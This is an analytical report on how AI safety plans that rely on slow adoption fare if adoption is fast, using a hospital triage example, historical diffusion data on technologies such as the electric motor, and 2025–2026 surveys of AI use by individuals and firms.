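# AI safety plans that assume slow adoption, and how they fare if adoption is fast

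## What adoption lag is and why safety plans depend on it

Adoption lag is the time between an AI model's release and when people and organisations depend on it. A new model may be available to millions of people within hours, but they still have to try it, learn what it is good for and rearrange their work before losing it would hurt them. Many proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on this lag. Their proponents expect users to run into a model's faults, engineers to build defences and legislatures to pass laws while the world can still do without the model.

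The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo observe in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) that the wish to "buy time" for countermeasures is widespread among the leading AI companies. In one version of their mathematical model of regulation, a dangerous technology becomes safe at a rate λ(l, t), where l is the technology's scale and t is the date. They assume that λ never rises as l grows, so a month of work on a remedy is at least as likely to succeed while the technology is small as when it is large. This assumption is plausible, since retraining ten nurses is easier than retraining ten thousand.

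Researchers disagree about how long the lag will last. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, some researchers expect organisations to move fast once they see productivity gains, while others think that organisations and regulators need years to adapt regardless of what the technology can do. The disagreement matters for policy because rules designed for rapid deployment may come too early, while rules that assume slow adoption may fail to manage the risks.

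Six plans lean on the lag:

- Iterative deployment means releasing a series of ever stronger models so that developers and society learn from each before the next. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has made this a principle, and its chief executive, Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that such mutual adjustment "requires time".
- In a staged rollout, a developer gives a system to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong.
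- A head start is a period in which only vetted defenders have a dangerous capability, so that they can, for instance, find and patch holes in software before attackers get the same tool, a case for restricted access that an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, sets out.
- Learning from incidents means collecting reports of failures and fixing the cause before the same failure spreads.
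- Under later regulation, lawmakers wait for evidence of harm and then write rules to fit it.
- Social adaptation is the slow adjustment of habits and institutions to a new risk. Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), give the rise and fall of smoking and of pedestrian road collisions in the United Kingdom as examples.

### From release to dependence

Adoption lag starts at release, the date when people outside the developer can first use the model. For example, a hospital may want an AI tool for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by how urgently they need care. If it signs a contract a year after the model's release, that year is part of the lag.

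Then a few nurses try the tool on quiet shifts. The hospital now counts towards uptake, which is the share of people or organisations that use AI at all. Uptake is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of how much work has changed.

Integration begins when AI becomes part of how people work and they hand real tasks and decisions to it. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai had at least partly integrated AI by the summer of 2025, when researchers surveyed their nurses for *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*. The departments' triage system drew vital signs directly from hospital records, analysed the patient's main complaint and recommended one of four urgency levels. Every nurse surveyed had used it for at least three months. A hospital that went further might redesign the intake desk around the software and plan its shifts assuming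 the software will sort patients.

An organization is dependent on a system when switching it off would be hard because people, skills or alternatives are gone. In the example, this happens when the nurses who used to do triage by hand leave and the hospital does not replace them. This last step is an assumption. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* describes these systems as tools that can complement nurses' judgment rather than replace it, and a hospital that used them that way might never become dependent.

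In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an organisation that depends on an AI system may keep both the legal authority and the physical access to stop it, and still find stopping it very hard because it has no workable alternative. The hospital's managers, for example, can cancel the contract on any day they like, but they can't find eight experienced triage nurses by that evening.

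People who stay in their jobs can also lose skills, although the evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of colonoscopy in which the share of unaided examinations where doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance became routine. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop, and Sánchez treats it as a signal that needs testing. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of an AI detection aid. Experienced doctors found at least one sizeable polyp in 28.3% of examinations before they had the aid and in 27.2% after losing it. Inexperienced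 doctors improved while they had the aid, and afterwards were not significantly better or worse than at the start. The trial was small, and some of the inexperienced doctors did only a handful of examinations in the final phase. Still, it is a reason not to infer dependence from use alone, since people can work with AI for months and remain able to work without it.

### How fast AI improves and how fast people build it in

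Improvement speed is the rate at which AI itself gets better, while integration speed is the rate at which organisations build it into their work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process more finely into invention of new methods, innovation in products, adoption by a person or firm, and diffusion, the social process through which adoption spreads. They expect diffusion to take decades, and they intend that argument to hold even if progress in methods speeds up without limit. Instant availability does not change their conclusion, because people still need time to change their workflows. Separating improvement speed from integration speed is useful even to readers who reject this forecast, since either can be high while the other is low.

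If both are slow, the hospital gets modest updates to a tool it is still trying out, and every plan on the list has time to work.

The possibility that AI improves slowly but is integrated quickly gets less attention than it should. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described the gap between what AI could do and how most people were using it as "immense". With a gap that large, AI progress could stop tomorrow and hospitals could still spend the next two years rushing to install existing systems. Engineers would be studying systems that weren't changing, so a fault they understood in March would still be the same fault in September. But the lag would still shrink, so a pause in development doesn't guarantee slow adoption.

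Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for fast improvement with slow integration, and OpenAI similarly predicted in 2025 that daily life would feel "surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress. In this case, the hospital has years to find out what the tool gets wrong. But by the time the staff understand one model, the vendor may have released several more, and lessons from the old model may not carry over. Once the hospital depends on the tool, the vendor can also put a new model behind the same screen overnight. The adoption lag for that new model is close to zero, however long the nurses took to accept the previous one.

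Safety planning is hard if AI both improves quickly and is integrated quickly. OpenAI contrasts the "normal technology" view, that society will have a chance to adapt and ordinary policy tools should work, with the view that superintelligence will develop and spread at unprecedented speed. If the second view is right, the company wrote, nobody should expect typical regulation to do much. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, recommends using the "adaptation buffer" to build defences. This is the period between when it becomes clear that a dangerous capability is coming and when it is widely available. But if several such threats arrive together within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

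### Response time against adoption lag

Response time is how long it takes people following a safety plan to notice a problem, understand it and put a remedy in place. The basic test for a plan that relies on correction after release is whether its response time is longer than the adoption lag. If it is, the remedy arrives too late, when people can no longer do without the faulty system.

Sienicki and Sienicki break intervention into four steps: detect, understand, decide and intervene. The steps can overlap, and an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone has understood it. But detection alone can be slow, since some faults appear only once a system is in use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two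 thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. This was partly because the model had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that would not be available when the prediction mattered.

Suppose that the triage tool has a fault of this kind and rates elderly patients with unusual symptoms of a heart attack as less urgent than they are. Say it takes four months for someone to see the pattern, two to trace the cause, one to settle on a remedy and five to retrain and retest the model. The response time is twelve months. What those twelve months mean depends on the lag, and three test speeds, measured from release to dependence, mark out the range:

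- Ten years. When the pattern comes to light in month four, the triage nurses are all still there. The hospital can go back to sorting by hand that same week and wait for the repair. Such a return to the earlier state is called a rollback.
- Two years. The repaired model arrives halfway to dependence. Some nurses have gone and a rollback would be expensive, but the hospital could manage one.
- Three months. The hospital becomes dependent a month before anyone notices the fault. For the next eight months it must choose between a tool that it knows to be faulty and an emergency department without working triage.

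These speeds are assumptions for comparing plans, not forecasts. For comparison, coding assistants took one to four years to reach widespread adoption among software developers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Diagnostic AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, clinical integration and training before hospitals use it widely. Both intervals end at widespread use, which may come well before dependence or never lead to it.

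The test's most important limit is that a response time longer than the adoption lag does not by itself show that safeguards are inadequate. Sienicki and Sienicki give this caution about their own comparison of two intervals, which the test adapts. Their first interval is the time between one consequential change to deployed systems and the next, whereas adoption lag runs from a single model's release to dependence on it. The caution applies to both because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. If a standing rule sends every patient over seventy with breathlessness straight to a doctor, whatever the tool recommends, it prevents much of the fault's harm, however late the repair. The hospital can also refuse to go live until an independent audit is complete, in which case the slow response causes some inconvenience but no deaths.

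Passing the test doesn't prove safety either. A ten-year lag lets the hospital recover easily, but it doesn't help the patients sent to the waiting room in the first four months. Some releases can't be rolled back at all. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer can't recall it even the day after release, when nobody depends on it yet. Defenders' head starts have a different deadline. They end when attackers get the capability, and attackers don't need to rebuild a workflow before using it.

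### Four questions for every plan

Because the plans use the lag in such different ways, a single verdict on "fast adoption" would be of little use. Each plan has to answer the same four questions:

1. What must happen during the lag?
2. How long does that take?
3. What could shorten the lag?
4. What is left of the plan if the lag is gone?

The hospital plans to watch the tool and fix what goes wrong. For that plan, the answer to the first question is that somebody must compare the tool's ratings with what later happened to the patients. The answer to the second is the twelve months above. The lag would be shorter if a budget cut made the nurses leave sooner, or if the model were changed overnight.

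The fourth answer depends on what the hospital did beforehand. Sienicki and Sienicki list independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over as ways to make interruption easier. A hospital that keeps two trained triage nurses on every shift and has them sort patients by hand one day a month can still turn the tool off, however heavily it uses it. It has lengthened its adoption lag without slowing its adoption, but it still pays the salaries that the tool was probably meant to save.

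## How slowly earlier technologies spread, and whether AI must do the same

The case for a long AI adoption lag is mostly historical. Steamships, telephones and electric motors took decades to spread, and people who expect AI to spread slowly usually argue that it will meet the same obstacles. Economists have measured these earlier lags in some detail, but safety plans depend on a slightly different interval.

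### Two centuries of measurements

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data from 1820 to 2003 to estimate how long 15 technologies took to get from invention to use in 166 countries. They also call this interval the adoption lag, but "arrival lag" is a safer name because the interval starts at invention rather than release and ends when a country takes up the technology, possibly long before anyone depends on it.

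Records of first use are patchy, so Comin and Hobijn inferred when a technology arrived in each country from the curve of its use over time. In their model, use of a new technology climbs steeply at first and then flattens. A country whose curve for merchant steamships is still steep when another's is nearly flat probably started later. By this method, steam and motor shipping arrived in the United States in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. It reached Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The economists dropped about a third of their estimates as implausible or too imprecise, including some that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

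The average arrival lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The version published two years later, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45. The lag varied widely between technologies. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later had a lag 4.3 years shorter. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so lags began to shorten long before computers.

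Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Some of their average arrival lags:

| Technology | Invented | Average arrival lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
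| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The 4G figure counts people within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, so it mostly measures how fast phone companies put up masts. Solar power and electric cars are fairly recent but spread slowly, so a late invention date does not guarantee fast adoption. Fink and colleagues summarise the trend as a fall from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with their own estimates, since the only technologies in the set from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, at 7 and 2 years.

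An AI model that anyone with a browser can open reaches most countries with almost no lag, so the historical argument for slow AI depends on how much people use a technology after it arrives. People can have a technology for decades and make little use of it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that rich and poor countries have converged in when they first get new technologies, but diverged in how intensively they then use them. A later version of the paper, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), covers 25 technologies and treats timing and intensity of use as separate shifts of one curve. A late start moves a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. According to Fink and colleagues, developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies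 do.

### The S-curve

Economists often draw the spread of a technology as an S. Zvi Griliches did this in 1957 for hybrid corn seed on American farms. If s(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, the standard curve is

s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here t0 is the date at which half of them have adopted, and r sets the speed of adoption. While adopters are still rare, their number grows at a rate of about r a year. Growth slows as fewer people are left to adopt.

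The formula gives the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90%. At s = 0.1 the exponential term equals 9, so t = t0 − ln(9)/r. At s = 0.9 it equals 1/9, so t = t0 + ln(9)/r. The difference is 2 ln(9)/r, or about 4.39/r. A technology that takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90% has an r of about 0.15 a year, and one that takes 3 years has an r of about 1.5.

Suppose 10% of hospitals use the triage tool when its fault first appears, and the response time is twelve months. By the time the repair is ready, 11% of hospitals use the tool on the 30-year curve and 32% on the three-year curve.

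The logistic curve tracks only how many people adopt a technology, so it is a poor guide to how much they depend on it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer fit the curve when the measure includes how intensively people use them.

### Why factories took forty years to use electricity well

The electric motor is the best-known case of slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David compared it with the computer in 1990, when economists were puzzled that firms had bought so many computers with so little effect on productivity. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) restates the comparison. Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. By the end of that decade, electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American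 manufacturing. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and did not exceed half until the 1920s. By 1929 it had reached 78%, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

The figures for 1899 and 1929 imply an r of about 0.14 a year, or 31 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. The 30-year curve above therefore roughly matches the spread of the electric motor.

Devine explains that, in the meantime, factory owners were changing how power reached their machines. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the entire building. Many early buyers of electric motors replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single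 motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Later, owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and short shaft. Eventually they put a motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive, which let them remove the shafts.

Most of the gain came from this last step. Without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be lighter and built on a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and electricians could rewire one department without stopping the others.

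David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that factory owners had good reason to wait, because their old plants still worked and replacing them didn't pay. That changed as electricity from regional utilities became substantially cheaper after 1914–17, the end of mass immigration from Europe pushed up industrial wages, and firms invested heavily in new plant during the 1920s. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the labour and capital used) had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

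This history is weaker evidence for a long adoption lag than it looks, because individual factories could become dependent on electricity decades before anyone had worked out how to use it well. The Taftville mill gained little from it compared with the factories of the 1920s, but a mill that had scrapped its steam engine could not run without electricity. A hospital could likewise become dependent on AI by replacing its triage nurses with a tool that sorts patients no better than they did.

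Such transitions need not take forty years. David stresses in *Computer and Dynamo* that they depend on particular circumstances and earlier choices.

### Which causes of delay apply to software

Comin and Hobijn did not try to explain what determines the lags. The usual explanations are cost, equipment, skills, reorganisation, liability and regulation, which do not all apply equally to software that people use on devices they already own.

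Equipment was a large obstacle to adopting the electric motor and led to much of the cost. A factory owner needed motors and wiring, and often a new building to get the full benefit. A hospital with computers and an internet connection needs nothing new to try a chatbot. This difference in equipment is probably the main reason the internet spread so much faster than solar panels. Adoption still has costs when no new equipment is needed. David reports that owning a personal computer could cost an organisation ten times what it paid for the machine, in part because of support and learning. An AI tool has similar costs, since somebody has to connect it to the patient records and check its output. These costs can greatly delay integration, though they do little to delay a trial.

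Lack of training hardly delays the use of chatbots, because people can instruct them in ordinary language, but learning to recognise wrong answers takes longer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up to their essay, makes a related comparison with dial-up internet. People who got dial-up in the 1990s had often practised at work or at a friend's house while prices came down, and the web grew as they learned to use it. With AI, new capabilities are available to everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster. Even if they are right, people lose a period in which they could learn cheaply.

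Reorganisation still takes time. A hospital that downloads an AI system must still rewrite its shift plan and settle who answers for a wrong rating. But this mainly slows organisations that already have a way of working. The factories that delayed electrification were the ones whose drive shafts were still serviceable, whereas a company founded this year has no existing way of working to replace.

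Liability and regulation apply to both machines and programs wherever mistakes can hurt people. Unlike other causes of slow adoption, such as the time it takes to retrain nurses, a legislature or an insurer can change these rules for a whole industry on a particular date.

The obstacles to trying AI are mostly gone, but several obstacles to building it into serious work remain. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about how long those will last.

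### The "normal technology" argument and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor start by claiming that methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and tests little of the rest of a lawyer's job. They use self-driving cars to show how long it can take to turn a method into a product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers had to expand testing cautiously. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this learning in one sector after another.

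One objection is that AI can now do part of this work itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) points out that some companies write very little code by hand, and that Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, wrote about 90% of its own code. If turning a model into a product is mostly engineering, reducing the engineering work shortens the delay. Installation could also be faster if an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) wrote the software that links the triage tool to a hospital's records.

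In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so better technical design can't remove them. Such limits are easy to find in a hospital.

The case for slow adoption rests mainly on organizational steps that a software update can't speed up. An AI agent might write the link to a hospital's patient records in an afternoon, but managers still have to sign the contract, and somebody still has to find out how the night shift really sorts its patients. The objection that AI can speed up software work therefore succeeds against the claim that product development must be slow, but is much weaker against the claim that adoption must be slow.

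Narayanan and Kapoor's next premise is that safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes are costly. They compiled about 50 applications in which software predicts how individuals will behave to inform decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques, and none use transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Epic's sepsis tool, which looked accurate until hospitals used it, illustrates why caution makes sense.

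But the same example shows that hasty adoption happens, since hospitals were already using the tool when its faults came to light. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, as a case where regulators responded well. However, the new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading, came after the crash. Both cases involve correction after release, which takes time.

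The guide answers a version of this worry with figures from medicine. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor add that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage reckless use. This is reasonable evidence that most doctors were careful in 2024, but not much evidence about what hospitals will do under budget pressure with far better tools. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the argument, Narayanan himself lists "hasty adoption" and runaway bureaucracy as the two dangers that governments must balance.

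The premise that organisations change slowly rests on electrification and similar cases. The guide adds air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the comparison with electricity and personal computers, and proposes social media, search and smartphones instead, which took off within years. This is a fair point about uptake but less convincing about integration, because people could start using a search engine without their employer redesigning anything. The critique grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about institutions, but replies that slow institutions are evidence about institutions rather than about AI. That may be true when deciding whether AI is "normal", but a safety plan's prospects depend mostly on how fast institutions move.

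A better objection is that a company could give an AI agent an email account and a list of duties, much as it would a new employee, and leave the rest of the organisation alone. The closest thing to a reply in the guide is that the parts of a workflow AI takes over are seldom the bottleneck, because earlier software has already sped them up, while the bottlenecks are often legal or otherwise external. This suggests that a drop-in agent, like the motor at Taftville, would be quick to install but bring only modest benefits. Even so, if the company stops hiring people for those duties, it will depend on the agent whether or not productivity has risen.

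Firms that wait to adopt AI may also lose out to competitors. But American manufacturers competed with one another for decades while keeping their line shafts, and waiting hurt them only when new factories clearly outperformed old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write, however, that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that gains from AI feed arms races with little value to society. In such fields, firms might adopt AI quickly just because their rivals have.

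Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from these premises that the effects of AI will take decades, and that the right policy is resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and respond to unforeseen harms. In his slides, Narayanan recommends protecting institutions such as a free press, and investing in training and AI literacy. He also claims that nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands, makes shocks more sudden when they come.

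The most sweeping objection comes from the AI Futures Project. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself recursively within two to ten years, and will become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, as before, that self-improvement does not remove external limits. However, they acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if it is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. That should worry anyone whose safety plan needs decades of slow adoption, because an error that large could leave them with no time at all, rather than a few years less than they expected.

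If adoption is fast, the case for resilience holds up better than the forecast of slow adoption. A hospital that can sort patients by hand is safer at any speed of adoption, though it has less time to prepare if adoption is fast. The guide's claim that people needn't "fret as much about the speed of capability development" does depend on slow adoption.

### How unused capability can end a long lag

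Organisations that adopt AI slowly for years may later adopt it quickly. In the S-curve, the midpoint (t0) and the rate of spread (r) are separate quantities, so a technology can have a late midpoint and still spread very fast once it starts. AI could follow this pattern because models keep improving while organisations hold back, which widens the gap that OpenAI described in 2025. If the obstacles to adoption are removed, organisations can skip the intermediate models and install the best one available.

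Suppose regulators approve AI triage only eight years after its first release. Hospitals would then buy the year-eight model rather than the first one. It might do most of the triage work, and many hospitals would buy it in the same year. Adoption would have lagged the first release by eight years, but nurses would have had only months to discover the faults of the model hospitals came to depend on.

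Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this in the guide as evidence that diffusion is slow. They also report that use rose dramatically with GPT-5, because OpenAI had added a switch that chose the model automatically. That one product update ended a long delay without users having to learn anything or change a habit.

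The productivity surge of the 1920s is the historical precedent, but it happened without faster uptake of electricity. David and Wright put the electric share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, about the same slope on the S-curve as in the previous twenty years. Factories changed how they used the power, so someone who tracked only the share of electric motors would have seen nothing unusual coming.

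There are reasons to doubt that AI will repeat this surge. Its backlog of unused ability may be smaller than benchmarks suggest, because some high scores may not reflect useful ability. The surge in manufacturing also needed cheap power, high wages and new investment together, and it still took a decade. Software could spread faster because it doesn't require new buildings, but an organisation that quickly hands its triage desk to AI still has to work out who does what.

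## How widely and how deeply AI is used now

Most people in the United States now use AI at least occasionally and about a quarter of firms do, but very few firms have rebuilt any of their work around it. Most of the available figures measure only how many people or firms use AI.

### Use by individuals

In May 2026, 62% of people surveyed in the United States said they used generative AI, meaning software such as chatbots that produces text, images or code. Nearly 90% of those who use it do so every week, but only a quarter do so every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several surveys. That means about one person in six uses it daily. The surveys may miss some use, because people don't always think of autocomplete and other built-in features as AI.

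Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's annual overview, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The comparison favours AI, because a family that wanted a computer in the 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, while most of ChatGPT's users already owned what they needed when it appeared in late 2022. Buying a computer was also a bigger commitment than using a free chatbot twice a month.

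The 53% figure also needs careful interpretation. The same report ranks the United States 24th in the world, at 28.3%, less than half the share in the surveys that the Stanford lab tracks. The two numbers almost certainly measure adoption differently.

Use at work is lower and mostly light. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports results from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 31% a year earlier, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. In more recent data, two of the three surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows show work use still climbing towards 50%, and the third shows a fall.

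### Use by firms

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. It has worded its main question on AI in three ways (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this to "any of its business functions". Since October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the government formerly called this AI.

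- Under the first wording, 3.7% of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025, as the economist Alex Tabarrok reports (Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*).
- Under the second, the share rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. These figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's transcription of the Bureau's results.
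- Under the third, the first two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name has not had much visible effect.

The first two series are based on different questions, so the jump between them doesn't show that adoption nearly doubled in the autumn of 2025. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could have answered no in September and yes in November without changing anything. The two questions also can't be calibrated against each other, because they were never asked in the same period. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* records that a government shutdown halted data collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025, just before the wording changed. A single conversion factor wouldn't work either, because the effect varied by industry. Allen found that the measured rate jumped by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing,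 presumably because manufacturers use AI far more in their offices than on the production line.

The growth rates within the two series are still similar. Logistic curves fitted separately to the figures from each wording give nearly the same speed, an r of about 0.5 a year. At that speed, firms would take between eight and nine years to go from 10% to 90% uptake, compared with about 31 years for the electric motor. This estimate assumes that nearly every firm eventually adopts AI, and it smooths over a recent acceleration. The share of firms using AI rose by about two points between mid-November and early May, then by five points in the next five months. Firms did not fully foresee this rise. In the first months of 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and by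 October the actual share was already higher.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison calculates that, averaged over the six surveys to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees and 23.3% of firms with one to four.

### Why other surveys find far more

Executives report much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The paper's October 2026 revision raises the figure to 78%, according to Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and work.

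Payment records give a figure in between. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, and Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives the exact figure as 55.9%. But the data covers businesses that make payments through the finance company Ramp, and these may not be typical. Benaich contrasts the figure with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

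A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), provides one more figure, which helps to explain the others.

| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | October 2026 | 25% |
| US firms using AI, weighted by employment (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI at work (Allen) | November 2025 | 41% |
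| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI (Benaich) | September 2026 | 56% |
| US firms whose executives report AI use, weighted by employment (Allen) | November 2025 | 78% |
| Respondents whose organisation uses AI, 97 countries (Benaich) | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |

Part of the gap comes from weighting. Imagine 99 firms with five employees each and one firm with 500. If only the large firm uses AI, then 1% of firms use it, but half of all employees work at a firm that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and provide 56% of the jobs, according to Allen. Allen thinks that differences in whom the surveys sample and what they count probably explain most of the variation.

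Weighting by employment accounts for only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the two surveys. When the Bureau's researchers weighted their own survey's answers this way, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 32%. The American part of the executive survey gave 78% at about the same time. Most of the remaining gap must have other causes.

Allen suggests several possible explanations. Firms answering the Census Bureau may take the question to mean substantial use, and 10 or 11% of them say they do not know. Executives may know more about the whole firm, or may feel pressure to report AI use because it sounds efficient. For example, an office manager filling in a government form might not mention the chatbot that the marketing team tried last month, while the finance director, asked whether the firm uses AI at all, would say yes.

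Both figures can therefore be accurate. Most American employees work for a firm where somebody uses AI, but in most American firms nobody has used it enough in the past two weeks for the person filling in the survey to report it.

### How much work AI does

The executives who reported such wide use also said it was shallow. They used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. More than 90% told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity. A three-year window may hide recent change because it includes a period when models were far weaker. In the October revision, the executives estimated the productivity gain at 0.2 percentage points a year and expected 0.6 points a year over the next three years.

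Other executives are more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found productivity gains that varied by sector. Still, Federal Reserve economists reviewed the American evidence in mid-2026 and concluded that most firms use AI lightly or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

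The Census Bureau's supplementary questions come closest to measuring how deeply firms have integrated AI. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Two thirds use it only to help employees with their tasks. Tabarrok reports from the same supplement that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use AI, while 15% had built new workflows. Since roughly a fifth of firms are adopters, only about 3% of American firms had built new workflows for AI by early 2026.

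Even fewer firms have delegated employees' work to AI. One adopter in ten said that AI had performed a task that an employee used to do. Among those firms, the share saying that AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. That is fast growth, but 7.1% of this group is only about one in 750 American firms.

A large experiment suggests why personal use is so far ahead. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 office workers for six months and gave a random half of them an AI tool inside the email, document and meeting software they already used. The tool mainly changed work that people could alter by themselves and had little effect on work they had to coordinate with colleagues. A nurse, for example, can draft her handover notes with a chatbot, but she needs the rest of the ward's cooperation to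 change how it does handovers.

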